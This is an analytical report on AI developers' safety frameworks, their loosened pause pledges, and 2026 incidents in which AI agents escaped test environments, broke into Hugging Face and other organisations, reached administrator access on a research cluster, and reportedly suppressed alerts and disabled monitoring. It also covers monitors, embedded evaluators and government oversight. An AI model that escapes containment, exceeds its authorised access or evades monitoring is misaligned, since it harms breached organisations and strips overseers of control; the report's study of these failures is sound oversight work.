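A simple example shows when this argument works. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe depends only on which company first builds a sufficiently powerful system, and is 5% if a careful developer is first and 15% if a careless rival is. If the careful developer has a 60% chance of being first, the overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15%, or 9%. If it pauses and its chance falls to 10%, the overall risk rises to 14%. But a pause might also give researchers and governments time to improve safeguards, or embarrass the rival into taking more care. If these effects halved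 the risk from both companies, the overall risk would be 7%. In this example, a pause lowers the overall risk if it cuts the risk from each company by more than about 36%.

The argument therefore depends mainly on how rivals and governments would react, and Anthropic offers little evidence about that. It acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. The argument also assumes that the company considering a pause is more careful than its rivals. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will pause.

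A promise to pause can also help even if the company never has to pause, because it gives staff a deadline for building safeguards. Anthropic says its old policy had this effect and led to better classifiers. It hopes the public roadmap will create similar pressure, but missing a goal hurts a company less than stopping work on its next model.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise when it removed its pledge to halt development from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. However, Stelling and colleagues show that the earlier version already said Anthropic "might decide to lower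 the Required Safeguards" if another developer built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. They scored that version's commitment to halt development at only 50%, the same as OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The old pledge was thus weaker than its reputation suggested, though removing it still made Anthropic's behaviour harder to predict.

Other developers have loosened their policies too. Google DeepMind's revised 2025 framework allowed the company to weigh how much risk a model adds compared with what competitors have already released. It also removed a numerical example of dangerous acceleration (a doubling of the pace of AI research) and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. In August 2025, it removed the specific capability thresholds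 in an earlier draft, a month after releasing a model that exceeded those for cyberattacks.

The Future of Life Institute also reports that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Meta has weakened its commitment to pause. Under Meta's framework, a model crosses the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which it would not if a rival had already released a model with the same ability. When several companies' requirements depend on what their competitors do, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them without anyone deciding that the risk is acceptable.

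A company may loosen a rule for a good reason, such as learning that its original threshold was in the wrong place. Anthropic published its reasons at length, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes by Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, these offers apply only if many companies in several countries stop together under terms that everyone can verify, and nobody has defined what would start or end such a pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the index as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

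### How far can the grades be trusted?

A company's published framework may not match what it does. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. Another company may have strong protections that it doesn't disclose, and would get too low a grade. The Future of Life Institute reduces this problem in its index by also assessing companies' behaviour. Its reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, for example, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. But the institute has to assume that official company reports are true, and it can't see some important information, such as how much companies spend on protecting models from theft.

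A grader can also pick the wrong document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for legal compliance, which Stelling and colleagues left out because the main policy was more comprehensive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is not among the three categories in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but anyone who read only that document would miss a risk the company has agreed to manage.

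Rankings depend on how the grader weights the parts. If Stelling and colleagues had left out governance and averaged the other three areas, OpenAI would have come first with about 33% and Anthropic second with 29%, while G42 would have fallen from third to fifth. (Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.) The index's ranking depends less on weighting, since Anthropic has the highest letter grade, or ties for it, in all six domains. But the index's scores depend on which domains the institute chose to include. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B−.

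Whether existential safety deserves a sixth of the grade depends on how likely one thinks it is that people will lose control of AI. Mistral's leaders play down such risks, so they would presumably regard an F in this domain as a difference of opinion. Some indicators are even closer to policy positions, such as one that gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the index's own reviewers objected from the opposite side, complaining that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and pay too little attention to people who are already dying, possibly a reference to the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

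The reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some saw nothing to evaluate on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means everyone chose C or half chose B and half D. Publishing the range of grades for each domain would solve this without naming any reviewer.

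Developers of open models, which anyone can download and change, also object that many criteria are written for companies that run their own models and can monitor users, block accounts or guard the model against theft. A developer can't do any of this once the model is on somebody else's computer. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are all known for open models, and all four got low grades. The objection is reasonable for criteria about monitoring, but it doesn't explain why none of the four has published a framework. A developer of open models can still decide which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, and test for them first. That decision matters more for open models because the developer can't recall them.

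The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also has an interest in low grades, because they help its campaign for AI regulation. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists the multimillion-dollar campaign, launched in February 2026, among the institute's announcements. The institute chose the indicators and the reviewers, one of whom runs an organisation that advocates AI regulation. It did not set the grades, though, and it publishes the evidence behind them, so a sceptic can check individual claims. Whether a company has a published framework or an independent auditor does not depend on the institute's politics, so those facts are more reliable than the letter grades based on them.

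The two gradings are not independent. To grade companies' frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades, so it is unsurprising that both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. The exact marks can't be compared. Anthropic's B− from the institute looks much better than its 34% from SaferAI, but the institute's reviewers were grading a newer policy on a different scale.

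A more direct test would be to check whether companies with higher grades keep more of their promises and contain accidents better. But nine companies are too few for a convincing statistical answer, and the comparison would be unfair to the companies with the most capable models, because they have the most opportunities for something serious to go wrong.

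## What did the events of 2026 show about developers' preparedness?

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into outside computer systems without permission. These incidents are evidence of what developers do when something goes wrong, whereas a framework's grade reflects what they have promised.

Four measures help in judging that conduct. Time to detect is how long a developer takes to notice a problem, and time to disclose is how long it then takes to tell the people affected and the public. Containment is whether the developer itself stops the agents, and how far they get before they are stopped. The fourth measure is what the developer changes afterwards, because the changes show which protections were missing. Even a well-prepared developer can have an accident, but it should notice quickly and already have somebody with the authority to respond.

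### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents in the test escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions to their tasks. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

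| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity knocks out an internal service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
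| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's time to detect depends on which event it is measured from. The alert came eight days after the break-in began, 14 days after the first security incident and about eight weeks after staff first saw warning signs. The eight-week delay is the most worrying, because somebody at OpenAI already had the information. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how extensively the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

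OpenAI did much better on disclosure, telling the public a day after it linked its models to the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had published its own account five days earlier without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI could therefore probably have stayed silent for longer.

OpenAI's containment was poor. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, caught and stopped the attack. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to a research cluster by the day OpenAI began shutting down the tests.

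Many of the protections that would have helped already existed, but OpenAI had not applied them to these tests. In later experiments, the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made agents less likely to compromise infrastructure, in some cases at least 100 times less likely. OpenAI also monitored agents' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, this incident is fairly easy for the current monitor to catch, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the warning signs in May had not led to an effective response.

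OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its Preparedness Framework already described in detail who decides how to handle a dangerous model, but authority over the company's own experiments was apparently less clear. These changes are specific and sensible, but OpenAI made them only after the attack, despite having ranked second in both gradings of developers.

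### How long did affected organisations and the public wait?

The table compares this attack with other incidents. The last column shows the time from first access (or from the escape, in the September case) to the disclosure shown.

| Incident | First access or escape | Disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July, to the public | 10 days |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
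| Anthropic: three organisations | April | 30 July, to the public | 91–120 days |
| Google | May | Confirmed about 19 September | About 110–140 days |
| OpenAI: agent in a training run | 20 September | By 25 September, to the public | At most 5 days |

Anthropic's incidents happened during security tests that it had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed them nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests the attack prompted Anthropic to review its records, although it could be a coincidence.

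The gaps combine the time taken to detect an incident with the time taken to disclose it, but slow detection and slow disclosure are different failures. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare access on 1 September, it would have taken 75 days to detect it and nine more to tell the government, which would call for better monitoring. If it had discovered the access on 25 June, it would have detected it within a week but waited 77 days to tell the government, which would call for a duty to notify victims.

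OpenAI's ten-day gap also looks better than it should because Hugging Face, a technology company, detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and published an account of it. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed, and disclosure would then have depended entirely on OpenAI.

The gap of at most five days in September suggests that OpenAI had improved. But this case is not directly comparable with the others, because the agent contacted an outside chatbot, which is much less serious than breaking into a company. A minor event that a developer finds in its own training run is also easier to disclose than a breach of government data.

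### What the companies paused

OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks, and moved staff to security and safety work. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while using smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research.

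OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after it published its account of the Hugging Face attack. That account describes the evidence OpenAI was collecting, but not how much it needed to resume. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers with restrictions on its cyber abilities. In its framework, OpenAI promises a halt at Critical but sets no conditions for ending one, so outsiders could not check whether it had met its own standard.

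In September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and promised to resume training only when confident that additional safeguards were in place.

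OpenAI also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI did not abandon the line of models, and Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It continued to develop new models, and finished training two of the unreleased models in METR's assessment between August and October, according to The Indian Express. The pause therefore restricted only certain kinds of training, and would not have given governments or researchers much extra time.

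### Do the pauses show that controls work?

The events of 2026 may show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's controls worked. Both companies stopped profitable work without a court order, and OpenAI withheld a model after its own tests revealed faults. But the companies built many of these controls only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which may instead show that they were poorly prepared.

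The August pause does little to distinguish between these readings, because a developer with good controls and one that only reacts to disasters would both probably pause after attacking another company. The shelved release is more informative. If a developer with good controls would withhold such a model 60% of the time and a reactive one 20%, the decision favours the first reading by 3 to 1. The true ratio is probably lower, because regulators and journalists were watching OpenAI closely by then and even a reactive company would have been cautious.

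The evidence from July fits the second reading better. OpenAI lacked monitoring on a dangerous test and noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had stopped it. By late September, the company was detecting and stopping some problems much sooner, but it still could not reliably keep agents inside their limits. Its new controls also rely heavily on monitoring. According to the California complaint described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that relies on monitors needs other barriers for when they fail, such as physically separating dangerous tests from the internet.

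### What outside reviewers could see

Outsiders had some access before these incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. They also decided which of that information METR could publish. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack did not begin reinforcement learning until May or June, so the review was too early to cover it.

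Testing a finished model just before public release would not have helped either, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on its models.

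Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the agents' behaviour during the attack but excludes the warnings in May and the alert on 19 July, which are the main evidence of how well the company detected the problem and passed on warnings. The public therefore relies on OpenAI's own account of how long it took to detect the problem. That account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI still chose what to include.

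### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. The report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

KSL reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Both versions put the speed-up below a factor of two, but the private one added that an overall speed-up above two seemed "plausible", according to Brinsa. The public statement was close to Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty that mattered most to readers. If a company thinks there is a 40% chance that it has crossed a warning threshold but reports only that it probably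 has not, its report is a poor basis for planning.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. Its criticism was about how fast the company was approaching more dangerous capabilities, and does not show that Anthropic concealed an immediate danger. Access to private records matters because nobody could have found the discrepancy by reading only the public report.

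### Have the companies kept their pledge on embedded evaluators?

In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could see models during training, talk to staff and check whether a company follows its own rules.

Anthropic has made more progress. It announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

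On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work under a new arrangement. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

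Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access later.

METR's heavily redacted November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from an earlier arrangement, as McCandlish explained in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, so it doesn't show how these terms work in practice. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be better evidence of how much Anthropic allows the public to learn.

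OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine controls, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research non-profit, will review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine what happens inside models during training.

The evaluators' access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. None of the evaluators can read the staff's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers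 worry it won't be enough* also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on a pre-approved list.

That restriction matters because in May an internal team had the crucial information, but its warning did not reach the right leaders. An evaluator who could read messages and talk freely to staff might have heard about it, but one who may talk only to approved staff is much less likely to hear of such a warning, particularly if the company doesn't yet know which employees have something important to report.

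Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI's programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and Apollo can explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affect its conclusions.

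METR's assignment may leave another gap. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run, but a review that covers only the largest run could miss a problem like the one behind the Hugging Face attack in a smaller run. The model mainly responsible for that attack was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why incident counts are a poor measure

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles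 it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

A count of more than 80 is evidence of a serious problem at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is less safe than a developer with a lower count. The number that outsiders see is

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose developer A has 100 incidents, detects 80 and discloses all 80. Developer B has 300, detects 30 and discloses 15. The public would see fewer incidents at B than at A, although B had three times as many, and it could see none at a developer that did no monitoring.

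Better monitoring can make a company look worse because it detects more incidents. OpenAI now monitors far more of its training and testing than it did in July, so its incident count could rise even if its agents behave better. A developer that runs ten times as many agents as another will also tend to have more incidents. A plain count also gives a minor breach of the rules the same weight as an attack by 700 agents.

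In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says that parts of Anthropic's August report alarmed him but left him with a moderately better opinion of the company. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He adds that his better opinion holds only if the company isn't omitting the worst. A lawsuit that relies on a company's own count of incidents could discourage other developers from looking for incidents or reporting them, unless the law requires both.

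A fair comparison would need the same disclosures from every developer.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could work out |
|---|---|
| Hours that agents spent using tools in training, testing and internal work | Incidents per hour of use |
| Share of those hours that the developer monitored | How much activity nobody checked |
| Share of planted rule violations that monitoring caught | Roughly how many incidents it missed |
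| Dates of first access, detection, containment and notice to victims | Each delay separately |
| Severity on a common scale, and who stopped the agents | Whether the developer contained the serious cases |
| Conditions for restarting paused work, and who confirmed them | Whether the developer followed its own rules |

Planted violations can be used to estimate how many real ones a developer's monitors miss. Suppose an outside tester makes agents break rules 100 times and the monitors catch 60 of the violations. If the developer has found 80 real incidents, the true total is about 80 / 0.6, or 133. Over ten million hours of agent work, that is about 13 incidents per million hours. The estimate is probably too low if real violations are harder to spot than planted ones, but it is much more informative than the count of 80.

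METR has helped OpenAI stress-test its monitors, and the two have preliminarily agreed to another assessment. Every developer could commission a similar test and publish the share of violations its monitors caught, without revealing which ones they missed. The risk of helping attackers is therefore a weak reason to keep the figure private.

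## How prepared are governments and the organisations that use AI?

Having the networks, skills and laws to use AI widely is a sign that a government or company can adopt AI, but weak evidence that it is prepared for the risks. People often call such organisations "AI-ready". A hospital could fit that description, using AI to read every scan, and still have no plan for when the system stops working.

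### What readiness indices measure

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores 174 countries in its *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, with data as of 2023. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 governments in the *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights. The table lists the components of both indices.

| Index and component | What it covers | Connection with risk |
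|---|---|---|
| IMF: digital infrastructure | Internet and phone use, cost of access, secure servers, postal reliability, mobile payments, online public services | Secure servers |
| IMF: human capital and labour market | Schooling, digital skills, science graduates, wage flexibility, job mobility, retraining, social protection | Help for workers who lose their jobs |
| IMF: innovation and economic integration | Research spending, AI papers and patents, credit, trade barriers, movement of capital and people | None |
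| IMF: regulation and ethics | How well the law adapts to digital business, government effectiveness and accountability | Indirect |
| Oxford: policy capacity | National AI policy, funding, international cooperation | Indirect |
| Oxford: governance | Principles, public-sector rules, compliance | Protection of rights and society |
| Oxford: AI infrastructure | Computing power, technical networks, data | Secure data flows |
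| Oxford: public sector adoption | Trying out and expanding AI in public services | None |
| Oxford: development and diffusion | AI companies, research, skilled workers | None |
| Oxford: resilience | Social, economic and environmental effects of AI | Monitoring and preparing for new threats to safety and security |

The IMF calculates its index by averaging the indicators within each of four components, then averaging the components. If the ten infrastructure indicators count equally, secure servers and postal reliability each make up 2.5% of a country's score. None of the index's 29 indicators measures whether a country could notice or contain an AI failure. The IMF describes the index as a measure of preparedness to adopt AI and advises against using it to rank countries.

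The Oxford index comes closer, mainly through its resilience component. But if the six components counted equally, a government whose resilience score fell by 30 points would lose only five points overall. Egypt scored 100 for policy capacity, level with the United Kingdom and Australia, but 62.81 for resilience and 57.5 overall, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. The score of 100 reflects well-organised policy, which may or may not help when something goes wrong.

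Changes in rank are also hard to interpret when the method changes. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the same edition in which Oxford Insights replaced its main question, so some of that rise may come from the new method. Earlier editions rated how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the new one rates how far it can harness AI to benefit the public.

Other indices focus more on rules. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) rates AI governance in 40 countries on 43 indicators, using policy documents among other evidence. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, scores how well central governments are prepared to use AI responsibly, taking into account guardrails such as oversight bodies. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* has no data for the United States or Germany because neither took part. A government can have an oversight body that has never handled an emergency,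 so even these scores are weak evidence of how it would perform in one.

### What governments can demand and check

A better test is what a government can make developers do, and whether it has the people and information to use that power.

| Arrangement | What it obliges developers to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provide information and access to models, report serious incidents, pay fines | Small evaluation team |
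| Laws in California and New York | Report serious incidents to the state | Different deadlines and start dates |
| White House accord | Nothing, as it is voluntary | No reports to regulators |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Nothing | Little money and no permanent head |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Depends on developers' cooperation |
| US–China incident channel | Nothing | Governments can share only what they know |

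The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The office used these powers quickly but gently. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies replied, including Chinese ones, and that a panel of 60 scientists advises the EU on such matters. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins by their agents, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened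 in Europe.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but Brussels had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Fining companies for hiding incidents can't get an incident reported if nobody noticed it.

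Staff numbers also limit the office. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. If all 36 evaluators did nothing else, they could run about 14 studies of that size at once, which is fewer than half the number of companies that answered the August requests. The office will have to choose which companies to examine closely and rely on paperwork for the others.

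The European Commission may open a formal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* attributes that date to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and the Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' answers. A case would probably depend on the AI Act's exemptions for research, because the agents escaped during internal tests. Regulators could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If that argument fails, the EU's powers will apply too late in a model's life to cover the kind of accident that happened in 2026.

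The EU has also begun enforcing a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, and that national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office therefore has to watch for deepfakes as well as AI agents that get out of control.

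The United States has no federal law that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, as Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

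Six technology companies signed the White House accord in September, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord does not require the companies to report to regulators and sets no deadlines. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which is not a regulator, is working on ways to report incidents.

Federal testing has become harder to judge from outside. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies on voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to an Associated Press report from November, reprinted by HeadTopics as *Staff at the US center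 for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while supporters hope the White House's attention will bring funding.

The Associated Press puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's, while Lee and Hedlin give $15 million against almost $90 million. With about six to eight times as much to spend, the British institute can hire more specialists and run longer tests. But neither it nor the American centre has a legal right to access models, so neither could compel a developer that refused.

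In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary scheme for testing how well models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company deciding whether to buy a model gets little reassurance from a test whose rules and results are unpublished.

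### The US–China channel

In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised another exchange in or by November. The channel could matter a great deal if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, because Beijing would need to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

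As of 11 November, the United States and China were still building a direct channel for communicating about AI, treasury secretary Scott Bessent acknowledged in a speech reported by Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that both leaders had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

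These promises are new since October and go further than any Trump had previously been willing to make. But neither country has shown that it could use the channel in an emergency. No federal rule requires American developers to report their findings to the government. In China, several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, and Lee and Hedlin find no central body for AI safety. Each side could test the channel by sending the other a practice warning at an unannounced hour and publishing how long the reply took.

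### What the NIST and ISO frameworks ask for

Organisations that use AI have two widely known guides. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides the work into governing (setting rules and responsibilities), mapping (finding out where and how the organisation uses AI), measuring the risks and managing them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles, records and regular reviews an organisation uses to control its use of AI. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against the ISO standard, but NIST offers no certificate for its framework.

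In practice, most of what both documents ask for comes down to six things.

| Practice | What the organisation should have |
|---|---|
| Inventory | A current list of its AI systems, with their purposes, data and suppliers |
| Named owner | Somebody who answers for each system and can switch it off |
| Testing | Results on realistic cases from before the system went into use |
| Monitoring | Records of errors, complaints and changes since then |
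| Incident response | Instructions for stopping a system and telling the people affected |
| Recovery | A way to keep working without the system, and conditions for turning it back on |

The NIST framework is more explicit about suppliers and calls for contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI systems or data from other companies. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for an organisation to settle which responsibilities belong to it, its suppliers and its customers, but covers working without a supplier less fully. A certificate is therefore good evidence that somebody has assigned responsibilities and reviews them, but much weaker evidence that the customer service team could work for a day without AI.

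In October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps such as watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down and confirming that it is contained before agents resume work. The agencies wrote the practices for frontier developers, but a bank that gives agents access to its systems could use most of them too.

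### A policy is not a drill

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* distinguishes between having an AI policy and acting on it better than most surveys do. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had had a data breach, and 63% of them had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Among those with a policy, only 34% regularly checked for AI tools that staff were using without permission. If both figures describe the same group, about 13% of the organisations had a policy and made those checks (0.37 × 0.34).

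The sample leaves out organisations that avoided a breach, and these may be better run. IBM also benefits from alarming results because it sells security products. The wording is a bigger problem here, because checking for unapproved tools is part of keeping an inventory, and an organisation could do it every month without ever practising a shutdown.

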